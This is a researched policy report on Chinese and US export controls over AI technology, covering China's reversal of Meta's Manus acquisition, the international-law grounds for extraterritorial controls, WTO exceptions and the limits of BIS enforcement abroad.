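Companies appear to be responding by moving their legal structure back to China. Many Chinese start-ups have a parent company in the Cayman Islands or another offshore center, which makes it easier for foreign funds to invest and later sell their shares. The Next Web reports that Moonshot and StepFun are considering reincorporating on the mainland. Withers describes similar discussions among start-ups that plan to list in Hong Kong, and says China's securities regulator has asked some applicants to dismantle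 their offshore structures first.

The regulator's approvals support these accounts. In the first quarter of 2026, it reportedly cleared one Hong Kong listing by a company with such an offshore parent, down from about 20 in a similar period of 2025. The Manus decision cannot explain the whole fall, because it came after the quarter had ended, the figures cover all industries, and the regulator had its own concerns about unclear ownership.

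### How the Chinese and US designs differ

The United States and China both fear that advanced AI will strengthen a rival, but they control different parts of the industry. US companies design the chips that foreign developers want to buy, so the United States can make demands of a company that has never operated there. China has less to withhold from a foreign AI company, apart from rare earths. It has more power over companies that began in China, because their founders usually have relatives, property, staff or customers there.

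| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main connection to activity abroad | Where people developed the technology | The item, the customer's headquarters, or a worker's US status |
| Who mostly has to comply | Chinese developers, founders and investors | Suppliers of chips, including many in third countries |
| Model access through an API | Outside the draft controls | Outside the 2025 control on weights, since repealed |
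| Staff | Limits on carrying technology abroad; exit bans; reported travel approval | License needed for certain work; travel is free |
| Main pressure | People and business inside China | Future chips, blacklists and access to the US market |

Most of the Chinese rules bind China's own companies and citizens when they go abroad, while the US chip rules depend heavily on suppliers in third countries. Of the Chinese rules, only the suspended rare earth rules would have depended as heavily on companies in third countries.

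Chinese controls can also be harder for a developer to plan around. BIS publishes its chip thresholds and explains most rule changes, whereas an AI executive in Beijing may learn of a travel rule by phone. US controls can be hard to plan around too, since BIS also sends confidential letters and there was a year of doubt about its headquarters test.

For a Chinese start-up, US and Chinese controls conflict. To escape the US headquarters test, it probably has to move its senior managers and much of its work to Singapore. China regulates such a move as an export of technology and may try to prevent it by stopping people at the airport. If the start-up instead moves its parent company back to the mainland to reassure Beijing, any supplier of advanced chips will know that supplying it requires a US license.

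The Chinese lab in the hypothetical Malaysian data center could face both US and Chinese controls without relocating. It develops the model in China but trains it on rented chips in Malaysia. If it uploads the personal information of more than a million Chinese users for training, it needs a data security assessment. If the finished model has 2.5 trillion parameters and the draft catalogue becomes law, the lab may also need a Chinese license to run it in Malaysia for customers, and Beijing would decide whether the model is too valuable to leave there. The Singapore owner still needs its US license for the rental, for which Washington would decide whether the model could make China too strong.

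## Why could China undo Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore company?

Meta, the US owner of Facebook, bought the AI company Manus in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the deal, and by September 2026 Manus was independent again. Manus had its headquarters in Singapore, but its founders had built the product in China.

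### From Beijing to Singapore

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks, such as researching a market and writing a report). In *The Compliance Of The Meta-Manus Transaction*, the Beijing lawyer Peng (2026) traces the launch to Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, which the founders and investors owned through Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands.

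People resold invitation codes for the first version of Manus, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026) describes an unsettled debate over whether Manus had made an algorithmic advance or had cleverly combined other companies' models.

In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US venture capital firm Benchmark had led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. The US Treasury's rules on investment in Chinese AI companies were already in force. According to *The Manus Decision* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis, US investors often ask start-ups with Chinese roots to dissolve their Chinese companies, move key staff abroad and stop serving Chinese customers. Morgan Lewis does not say that Benchmark made these demands.

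In June 2025 Butterfly Effect decided to move its headquarters to Singapore. Over the following months it laid off staff in China and transferred its core team and technology abroad. It did not need a new company for this, because the Singapore operator, which Chambers names as Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., has a registration number dating from 2023.

Manus announced on December 29, 2025, that it was joining Meta. The Associated Press's *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'* (2025) reported Meta's assurance that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners. That answered a likely American objection, but the Chinese government was worried about an American company owning Chinese technology.

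### The order and the separation

Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* dates China's first official step to January 8, 2026, when the commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology transfer and outbound investment.

In March, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao went to Beijing for meetings with regulators, who then barred them from leaving China. Quartz (2026) takes this account from Reuters, which relied on unnamed sources. Meta said the same month that the deal met all legal requirements and that it expected a good outcome.

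In a one-sentence order published on April 27, the NDRC, China's planning agency, prohibited the investment and told the parties to reverse it, but gave no reasons.

Meta had already absorbed Manus's operations, and *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) said the next day that it was unclear how Meta could undo the purchase. Meta began separating the companies by barring Manus staff from its internal data systems from the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). By June 12, the two companies no longer shared operations or data, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026).

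The shares needed a new owner, and in June The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors planned to pay $2 billion for the company. They included Tencent and two investment firms with long experience in China, HSG and ZhenFund. In July, *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) described negotiations over Tencent's stake.

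On August 11 Manus told users that it was becoming independent and would delete data that some of them had generated since December 29. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had to satisfy "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". Manus did not name the requirements, but the December 29 cutoff suggests that it was removing data from when Meta owned it.

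TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported on September 3 that the founders were running Manus independently again. On October 8, Manus's parent announced that it had raised more than $500 million. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

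China thus got Meta out of Manus, but it could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned in five months of working with the company. China also seems to have accepted Manus's move to Singapore. Manus had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, but in August Xiao reportedly told his staff that he would soon return to Singapore.

### Why China used investment review

China can reverse the sale of a company through investment review but not through export controls, as O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) and Morgan Lewis both point out. Many lawyers and policy analysts had expected it to use export controls, which the commerce ministry had mentioned in January.

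It was also uncertain whether the export controls covered Manus. Morgan Lewis found no entry for AI agents or large language models in the catalogue of restricted technologies, and thought the 2020 entry for recommendation systems fit poorly. Withers disagrees about that entry, but the October 2026 draft additions to the catalogue suggest that the ministries also thought it had gaps.

China reportedly also considered using its competition law. O'Melveny explains that the competition regulator would have needed to conduct a long review, find evidence of harm to competition, and publish a reasoned decision.

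In *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe argues that officials were probably concerned about the technology, data connected to China and an attempt to evade Chinese regulation. Other Chinese laws cover each concern, but investment review let the government act on all three at once without proving that anyone had broken any of those laws.

### How a Singapore company could fall under Chinese review

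The review rules cover direct and indirect foreign investments in China, but the NDRC has not explained how Meta's purchase of a Singapore company was an investment in China. Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) noted that the announcement left the basis for China's jurisdiction unknown. The lawyers are therefore reconstructing the NDRC's reasoning, even when they describe it as if it were public.

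The simplest explanation would be that Manus still owned companies in China. Peng writes that Beijing Red Butterfly and its Wuhan subsidiary kept some non-core business after the move. If they belonged to the group Meta bought, Meta indirectly acquired two Chinese companies. However, Morgan Lewis writes that the original Chinese company no longer existed. Even if Peng is right, it is hard to see why selling their leftover business would threaten national security.

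Peng argues more broadly that the transfer of staff and technology to Singapore and the later sale to Meta were one arrangement, because together they moved a Chinese company's core business into foreign hands. If Meta had bought the business directly from Beijing Red Butterfly, the review rules would plainly have applied, and Peng thinks the parties could not avoid them by adding a step. Combining steps in this way is a familiar response to evasion, but it works best if the founders already planned to sell when they moved. The published facts show only that about six months passed between the decision to move and the sale. Peng does not say how long a company would have to wait before the two steps counted as separate.

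The law firm Morgan Lewis believes the NDRC looked at where the technology was developed, where the engineers gained their expertise and how the intellectual property left China. If so, China could have a claim even if no Chinese company remained and nobody had planned a sale. That claim would also last the longest, since a company cannot change where its first product came from.

Each explanation would leave a company that moves abroad with a different way to escape review:

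| Basis for China's claim | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| The buyer indirectly acquires Chinese companies | Close them or leave them out of the sale |
| The move and the sale form one arrangement | Show that it moved for other reasons and sold later |
| People developed the technology in China | Replace the technology with work done elsewhere |

The order's reference to the Manus "project" is weak evidence for a broad reading. O'Melveny argues that the word supports one because it might mean officials were looking past the legal entity to the Chinese business behind it. But the English text in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) refers to the "Manus acquisition project", so the project is the purchase. The translation quoted in Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) does not contain the word.

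Peng's explanation seems the most likely, because it fits the rules' focus on investments and accounts for how quickly Manus moved and sold. But the Chinese government has not committed to one explanation, so the next company to move cannot safely rely on the narrower ones.

### Why Meta complied

No court in Singapore or the United States enforced the order. Chinese officials could not enter Meta's Singapore office and remove the Manus engineers, or change who owned shares in a Singapore company. *Meta's Manus Mess*, a MarketBeat article for investors, casts doubt on whether Meta and Manus were strictly obliged to obey. Morgan Lewis argues that China's ability to enforce such an order depends on how many connections the parties still have to China, and the Manus deal had several.

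**The founders were in Beijing.** Exit bans reportedly stopped the two people who best understood the company from leaving China, and if Meta had defied the order, they might have been kept there. Work continued without them at Meta's Singapore office. But Meta had bought the company partly for its people, and refusing would have meant risking harm to two of them.

The timing also suggests a link. In mid-August, days after Manus announced the separation, the *Financial Times* reported that China planned to lift the bans, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, in the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報), cited the same report and added that regulators had told Manus its operations would be unaffected once it had left Meta. The bans were therefore probably a means of pressure, though the government may also have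 wanted the founders available for its inquiry.

The exit-ban regulation of September 2026 was not yet in force. An older law already let central departments bar citizens who might endanger national security from leaving the country, but it is not known whether officials relied on it.

**Several of the sellers do business in China.** MarketBeat notes that many investors had received their money before the order, which normally makes a sale very hard to reverse. Here it may have made reversal easier, because these investors had the money to buy Manus back. They also had a strong reason to cooperate. Tencent depends on the Chinese government for permission to run much of its business, and Peng writes that a violation of the review rules goes on a party's credit record and can lead several agencies to penalize it. No public evidence shows that officials told the investors to cooperate.

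**Meta has many Chinese customers.** Facebook is blocked in China, but Chinese exporters buy advertising on it to reach shoppers abroad. Meta's annual report for 2024 attributed about $18 billion of revenue to China, which was 11 percent of the total and roughly nine times the reported price of Manus. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta earned $15.4 billion from customers in the Asia-Pacific region, out of $56.3 billion worldwide (Meta, 2026).

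China could have put some of that business at risk by discouraging its exporters from advertising with Meta. There is no public record of such a threat, and acting on one would also have hurt the exporters. But even without a threat, Meta could weigh that risk against the cost of undoing the purchase. At its current rate of sales, Meta takes in $2 billion in a little over three days, and the planned buyback would have returned most or all of the purchase price.

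**Any remaining Chinese companies** probably mattered least. Officials could have fined or closed them, but the companies had already lost their core business.

Meta's Chinese revenue and the founders' situation are together enough to explain why Meta complied, but we can only guess which mattered more. A company with no Chinese revenue might still have complied to protect the founders, and Meta might have complied even if the founders had stayed in Singapore.

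### Singapore's response

Singapore did not comment publicly for more than two months. On July 6, 2026, its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, told a Singapore-China forum that China's intervention had broken no local laws, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). He said Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States. He added that a technology company's home government decides whether the company may leave for Singapore.

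The first statement is easy to defend because the reported pressure on the founders took place in China and the companies carried out the separation themselves. It would be much harder to defend if Chinese agents had searched an office in Singapore. Finding that nobody broke Singapore law also does not require accepting that the Chinese order had legal force there.

Chee concedes more in his remark about the home country, by which he evidently meant China, although Singapore could also be considered Manus's home. His principle concerns whether a company may leave, but Manus had left China months before Meta bought it. China's order stopped a later sale to an American buyer, after Singapore had already admitted the company. A government can accept that China may stop a start-up from leaving without accepting that China may control who owns it afterwards, but Chee's reported remarks do not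 distinguish between the two.

Singapore has practical reasons to be vague. It wants Chinese founders and American investors to keep using it as a base, and taking either side would put off some of them. But founders who hoped a Singapore headquarters would protect them from Beijing now know that Singapore's government will not argue their case in public.

### Would the order work against another company?

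China showed in the Manus case that it is willing to reverse a completed foreign purchase of a company that has moved abroad, and that it can do so without the host state's help. The case does not establish a legal rule that all technology from China remains under Chinese control. The NDRC published no reasoning that a later company could compare with its own situation, and no court reviewed the order.

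The case also cannot show which source of pressure was necessary, because all were present at once. A harder test would be a company whose founders have foreign passports, no close relatives in China and no plans to visit, and whose buyer sells nothing there. China could still issue an order, but it would have few ways to punish anyone who ignored it. Such companies are probably rare among recent Chinese start-ups, but founders can copy part of the arrangement. For example, a chief executive invited to a meeting in Beijing may prefer to join by video call to avoid travelling to China.

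Chinese commentators have presented the order as limited. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, argued in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* that the decision did not forbid AI companies to go abroad. The founders appear free to return to Singapore, which supports that view. The order may therefore affect the sale of AI companies to American buyers much more than their relocation abroad.

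Morgan Lewis warns that the US government may treat China's claim over a company as evidence that the company is still Chinese. US rules on investment in Chinese AI companies could then still apply to a start-up that moved abroad to attract American investors, even though it has given up its Chinese staff and customers.

Suppose the founders of the lab that rents chips in the hypothetical Malaysian data center move to Singapore. If they sell the whole company to a US buyer soon after leaving, the case closely resembles Manus, and China would probably try to block the sale. If they sell only a copy of their finished model, the buyer is not obviously investing in China, so export control may be the better tool, especially if the draft catalogue entries become law. In either case, China's chances of blocking the sale would depend heavily on whether the founders, their families or the buyer's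 customers were still in China.

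## Is it lawful for a state to regulate exports between other countries?

No treaty settles when a state may regulate a deal in other countries. The answer depends mostly on custom, meaning what states regularly do because they believe the law allows or requires it, and on whether other states object. China claimed this authority in its order against Manus, which concerned the sale of a Singapore company to an American one. The US claims it through the direct product rule, which covers chips that a Taiwanese factory ships to Malaysia.

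Many lawyers now think a state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates, which gives states less freedom to legislate about events abroad than the *Lotus* judgment did in 1927. In a 2022 talk, Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Century of Changes in Extraterritoriality*, the American law professor William Dodge lists six recognized connections. Four of them matter for export controls: territory, nationality, protection of the state, and effects within it.

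### The four grounds

Territory is the simplest basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate people, goods and conduct inside its borders, so a US rule on a shipment leaving California needs no further justification.

A state may also regulate its nationals wherever they are. A company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated or has its registered office. The leading case is *Barcelona Traction* (1970), in which Belgium sued Spain over its treatment of a company incorporated in Canada. Belgians held the great majority of the shares, but the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not bring the claim (Institut de Droit International, 1993). By the same logic, a company incorporated in the Netherlands remains Dutch even if Americans own all of it.

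The protective principle lets a state regulate foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens its security or basic functions. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, gives espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and plots to evade its immigration laws as typical examples. The threatened state can legislate against these acts because the country where they happen might not prohibit them.

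Under the effects doctrine, a state claims jurisdiction over foreign conduct that has direct, substantial and foreseeable effects inside its territory. The doctrine grew out of American antitrust law, because a price-fixing agreement between two foreign manufacturers can raise prices in Chicago. European governments protested against it in the 1970s and 1980s, but a disputed legal ground can gain acceptance when its objectors start using it. The European Union's top court accepted a similar claim for European competition law in 1988, and China wrote one into its antitrust law in 2008.

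The doctrine still has limits. In 2018 US prosecutors charged Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, with bank fraud over a meeting in Hong Kong. The United States could argue that the meeting led a bank to keep clearing Huawei's dollar payments through New York. Dodge told a Canadian court that this connection was too weak. Conflict of Laws' *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* also expresses doubt that any such effects were substantial enough.

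### Fruehauf and the trailers for China

The first classic dispute arose in the mid-1960s, when the French truck manufacturer Berliet ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France to export to China. Fruehauf-France was a French company, but Americans connected to the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of it, and the United States had an embargo against China.

US authorities began investigating the sale. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Fruehauf's international division then told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract. Berliet refused to release it and threatened to sue. Raoul Massardy, the French head of Fruehauf-France, resigned, and the French minority on the board took the dispute to a commercial court.

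The Americans argued that a French court had no right to override the majority owners. The court considered how cancelling the order would affect the company. Berliet accounted for 40 percent of its exports, the damages could exceed five million francs, and more than 600 employees would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. The court appointed a temporary administrator to run Fruehauf-France and complete the order, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld this in May 1965. The US Treasury then dropped the matter, since the American owners no longer controlled the company.

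The French judges relied on company law, so they did not have to decide whether the US embargo was lawful. Their order also helped the parent company in Detroit, which could tell the US government that it was no longer able to comply.

The case shows why an order to a parent company is legally awkward. Institut de Droit International avoids the word "extraterritorial" for such orders because the government is addressing a company on its own territory. An order that makes every subsidiary use the same accounting rules may draw no objection, but one that makes the parent stop a French subsidiary from performing a French contract puts the subsidiary in direct conflict with French law.

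### The Siberian pipeline

The second dispute involved several governments and an early version of the direct product rule. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the controls to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to foreign companies using American technology under license.

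The extension applied to some technology that had left the United States years earlier, as long as the foreign company still paid royalties to an American licensor or had promised in a contract to follow US export rules.

Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, had agreed to supply 21 compressors for the pipeline, and it shipped the first three on August 26. According to *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984), the Commerce Department asked for an order barring Dresser France from all dealings in US exports two hours after the Soviet ship sailed, and got it the same day. Twelve days later the department narrowed the order to oil and gas equipment. It also issued orders against companies in France, Italy, Scotland and West Germany.

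Dresser said that the French government had ordered it to deliver and that its employees faced penalties if they refused. The US government replied that Dresser had encouraged France to give the order. A federal court in Washington refused to suspend the export ban.

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had already protested. European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982) considers each possible ground for the controls. It argues that the United States could not rely on territory, because the companies and their conduct were in Europe, or on nationality, because the companies had their registered offices there and "goods and technology do not have any nationality". The US government had also relied on its powers over foreign policy, not national security, which weakened any appeal to the protective principle. It adds that sales from Europe to the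 Soviet Union had no direct effect on the United States.

The European Communities added that the United States itself would not tolerate such treatment. American law forbade US companies to join certain foreign boycotts, yet the US government was telling European companies to carry out an American embargo.

A Dutch judge reached much the same conclusions a month later. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), a French buyer had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor, was a Dutch company with an American parent. Sensor refused to deliver because it thought it had to respect the US embargo, according to Quimbee's brief on the case.

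On September 17 the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. It treated the company as Dutch, partly because a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States assigned companies to the country under whose law they were formed. The court found no threat to US security that would justify the embargo, and no direct and unlawful effect on US territory. It accepted that a Dutch court could sometimes give weight to a foreign country's export rules, but not when that country had exceeded its jurisdiction.

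Reagan lifted the pipeline controls on November 13, after the United States and its allies had reached an understanding on trade with the Soviet Union. No court had ordered him to lift them. The legal objections mattered because European governments were willing to act on them, and the United States could have kept enforcing the controls only by punishing more of its allies' companies.

### How the current rules fit

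The table applies the four grounds to today's rules.

| | Territory | Nationality | Protection | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-person rule | For people in the United States | Strong | Seldom needed | Seldom needed |
| Direct product rule, for a chip sold from Taiwan to Malaysia | None | None | Arguable | Weak |
| Headquarters test, for the same sale to a Chinese-owned buyer | None | None, unless the seller is American | Arguable | Weak |
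| China's claims over technology developed there | Strong while it is leaving China | Strong for Chinese citizens and companies | Arguable | Weak |

The US-person rule is the easiest to defend. Dodge considers nationality a sufficient basis for the 2022 restrictions on Americans who support Chinese chipmaking. Those restrictions also define a US person to exclude separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, which the 1982 definition included, so BIS avoids the claim that the Dutch judge rejected. Permanent residents living abroad are a harder case because they are still citizens of another country.

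The direct product rule relies on where the Taiwanese factory's designs and machines came from, not on who owns the factory. If technology has no nationality, that origin is not one of the traditional grounds for jurisdiction. The effects principle gives the rule little support, because a chip sale harms the United States only if somebody trains a model with the chip and then uses the model against American interests. The rule therefore needs the protective principle, or a new ground based on where technology comes from. Dodge calls the second possibility an open question.

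The European Communities cited decisions from Hong Kong in 1953 and Antwerp in 1966 for the view that US authority over American goods ends once they are unloaded abroad. On that view, BIS would also need a separate justification to control what a Malaysian data center does with US-made chips it already owns.

The headquarters test relies on the nationality of the buyer's parent company, which does not support US jurisdiction. A parent in Shenzhen connects the buyer to China but does not connect the Taiwanese seller to the United States. The test is also hard to reconcile with the protective principle, which Voetelink describes as depending on a person's conduct, not status. BIS can reasonably say that a Chinese company may have to share technology with the Chinese military, but this argument is much less persuasive for Volvo's engineers in Sweden than for an AI lab with defense customers.

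China has a clear legal basis for controlling technology that leaves its territory or that a Chinese citizen carries abroad. The basis for its order on the sale of Manus is less clear. The order had a territorial basis if Meta indirectly acquired companies in China. But if China relied only on where engineers had first developed the product, its claim had the same legal gap as the direct product rule.

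When Dodge gave his talk, he knew of no country other than the United States that regulated activity abroad because of where technology came from. China has since written, then suspended, such a rule for rare earths. China can still object that US controls are too broad, but it cannot easily argue that the origin of technology is never a valid basis for regulating activity abroad.

### Has the direct product rule gone too far?

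Teter accepts that the protective principle can justify a narrow direct product rule, such as one that stops sales of military equipment to a foreign army. She objects to the versions for marked companies on the Entity List, which cover nearly any product. She argues that if BIS has left a robot vacuum cleaner off the Commerce Control List and allows its sale almost everywhere, it can hardly claim in good faith that selling the vacuum to a Chinese computer maker threatens US security.

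She makes a similar objection to the suspended Affiliates Rule. The rule would cover a company if a British investor owned half of it and fifty listed companies each owned one percent, although none of the fifty could control it. It would not cover a company in which one listed shareholder owned 49 percent and hundreds of small investors owned the rest, even though diversion is much more likely in that case.

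Her other evidence is that the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths, which she takes as proof that the government was using the rule for economic leverage. The inference is weaker than she suggests, because armies need rare earth magnets too, and governments have often traded away weapons they considered important to their security. The January 2026 policy on the H200 may support her more strongly, since it gave a Chinese company a better chance of getting the chip in Shanghai than in Dublin, for no obvious security reason.

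Voetelink, who gives the main defense, finds the direct product rules generally consistent with international law because the United States has tied each recent expansion at least partly to national security. He thinks BIS may have learned from 1982, when it cited only foreign policy. But he warns that states can abuse the protective principle by defining their security too broadly, and he finds BIS's explanations rather general.

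Voetelink and Teter disagree about which rules are legally defensible. Voetelink accepts the Huawei rule because the United States feared that Huawei's equipment would let China spy on American networks, and espionage is a traditional concern of the protective principle. He is more doubtful about the 2022 rules on AI chips, because training a model is very different from counterfeiting or spying. Teter objects less to controls on specific sensitive products, including the AI chip rule, but thinks the Huawei rule has expanded too far.

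For AI chips, Teter's approach seems more useful. Espionage explains why the United States may keep Huawei's equipment out of its own networks, but not why a Korean company may not sell Huawei a $5 image sensor. The AI chip rule at least covers the product BIS says it fears. Its weak point is that it restricts too broad a range of customers.

State practice also helps the United States, though less than it first appears. A direct product rule has existed since 1959, and the recent expansions drew far fewer protests than the pipeline controls did. But BIS exempted many allies from the expansions that would have affected them most. An exempted government has little reason to complain, so its silence does not show that it thinks the rule is lawful. Voetelink himself says people could mistake the lack of criticism for acceptance.

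Another defense is that foreign companies agreed to these conditions. A chipmaker that buys an American machine or licenses American software usually signs a contract promising to follow US export rules, and it could have bought elsewhere. A company that signed in 2025 also knew much better what it was accepting than Dresser France did when it licensed its technology in 1976.

The European Communities rejected the argument from contractual consent in 1982. A private contract cannot give a government powers that international law denies it, and a company cannot waive its own government's right to object. Consent is also lacking in some cases. A company that bought its factory's machines second-hand may never have promised to follow US rules, and even such a promise is weak evidence of consent to a rule that BIS writes ten years later.

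### Trade law and the security exception

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) main treaty on goods, bans most export restrictions other than taxes. A US rule that stops a Taiwanese chip from reaching China may breach that ban, because the text does not clearly limit the ban to goods leaving the country that imposes the restriction.

The United States would rely on the exception in Article XXI. It allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or goods for supplying a military, or is taken during a war or another emergency in international relations. The words "it considers" leave a lot to the member's judgment, and the US government says they leave the decision entirely to the member.

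In 2019, a WTO panel ruled on Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists and whether the member is invoking its security in good faith or just relabeling a trade interest. Russia still won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency. In 2022, other panels rejected a US security defense of tariffs on steel and aluminum because they found no emergency that was serious enough.

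The exception for military supplies would cover controls on chips for a Chinese military laboratory, but controls on chips for a Chinese game studio would probably need the emergency exception. A panel would then have to decide whether US-China rivalry is serious enough to count as an emergency. China began a WTO case against the US chip controls in December 2022, but the case does not appear to have produced a ruling.

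A ruling might change little anyway. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the panel's decision then has no legal force until the appeal is heard. The United States did this after losing the steel cases.

Malaysia would have no better prospects in other international courts. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it there. Malaysia could therefore bring a claim about its sovereignty only if the United States agreed to be sued or a treaty between them gave the court jurisdiction.

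### What US law authorizes and what courts can review

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". It applies whether the person handling the item is American or foreign, so Congress clearly wanted the law to operate abroad. The Act does not specify what makes a foreign-made item subject to US jurisdiction.

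Teter argues that Congress thereby left international law's limits in place. She relies on the *Charming Betsy* rule, from an 1804 Supreme Court case, under which courts read an unclear statute so that it does not violate international law. She also points out that, under the Act, controls the United States imposes alone "should be limited" to protecting specific interests, and the government is to consider American competitiveness.

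There are good answers to this. The direct product rule was almost sixty years old when Congress passed the 2018 Act, and Congress did not abolish it. *Charming Betsy* helps only if the statute is unclear. *Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, a 1983 note in the *Michigan Law Review*, had concluded that Congress meant an earlier export law to cover foreign subsidiaries and US-origin technology. The 2018 Act protects foreign policy interests as well as national security. US law may therefore permit a control because it serves foreign policy, even though that purpose made the pipeline controls so hard to defend internationally.

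Judges rarely get to choose between these readings. Federal agencies normally have to invite comments on new rules, and courts can strike down arbitrary ones, but the 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's work from both requirements. A company challenging the direct product rule usually has to argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers (acted *ultra vires*). It must show that BIS plainly violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, and the words "should be limited" are probably too weak to count as one.

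A Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed it over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang, and the company argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow listings for human rights reasons. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing and read BIS's powers broadly. Teter thinks the court misread the Act. She notes that the court was ruling on a request for temporary relief and that human rights differ from economic policy, so another company could still try to argue that the decision does not apply to its case.

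A company can get a fuller hearing if BIS fines it or formally takes away its export privileges, because courts can review those penalties. But a Singapore data center owner who thinks section 744.24 is unlawful would first have to rent out chips without a license, wait for BIS to penalize it, and then try to persuade an American judge. Most owners will apply for the license or turn the customer away.

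### What legality changes in practice

Legality matters most in the courts of the host state, as it did for Sensor. Suppose the Chinese lab has a contract to use 2,000 H200s in the hypothetical Malaysian data center, and the owner refuses access for lack of a US license. The lab could sue for breach of contract in Malaysia or Singapore. If the contract makes access conditional on US export approval, the owner should win without the court having to consider international law. If it does not, the judge may have to consider, as the Dutch judge did, whether the United States had the right to make the rule.

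If the lab won, the owner would be in Dresser France's position, with one country's court ordering it to perform the contract and another country's government ready to punish it for doing so. Some governments have passed blocking laws that deliberately create this conflict.

Even if the rule were found unlawful, BIS would still have its most effective penalty. Dodge points out that international law does not require a state to give foreigners access to its market. The United States may therefore refuse to sell its own chips to the Singapore owner, even if it had no right to control the rental in Malaysia. It would have more trouble justifying a fine or prosecution for the rental.

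Governments also use legal arguments to decide how much to help enforce another country's export controls. If a host state thinks a US rule is lawful, it can let inspectors in without seeming to surrender its sovereignty; if not, it has a respectable reason to refuse. This may be why BIS explains its security concerns at length even though few courts can review those explanations.

Washington also has to consider how China could use the same arguments. If American technology in a Korean factory gives the United States some authority over the factory's chips, Chinese technology in a Japanese magnet plant gives China similar authority over the plant's magnets. The United States could reply that its own security concerns are more genuine, but the Japanese company would still need licenses from both governments.

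## How well can these rules be enforced in another country?

A US official needs the owner's permission to inspect the racks in the hypothetical Malaysian data center and, in practice, Malaysia's as well. If either refuses, BIS can only respond by threatening something the owner has or wants in the United States.

### Inspections that need consent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) monitors exports through visits called end-use checks. In most of them, an official goes to see whether delivered goods are where the buyer promised they would be, but a few take place before BIS grants a license. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, all but 54 of them after delivery.

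Inspectors can confirm only what is in the building on the day they visit. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* mentions schemes in which companies took AI chips out of servers after an inspection. Inspectors who count chips also learn little about who is logging in to them.

If BIS cannot check a company, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which takes away license exceptions and requires suppliers to collect extra paperwork. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can do this when a host government has blocked a check for 60 days, and can move the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. A host state that keeps inspectors out may therefore harm the company it is trying to protect.

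### Staff and money

BIS has very few people for this work. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The table combines his figures with the bureau's total budget, as reported by the law firm Torres Trade Law.

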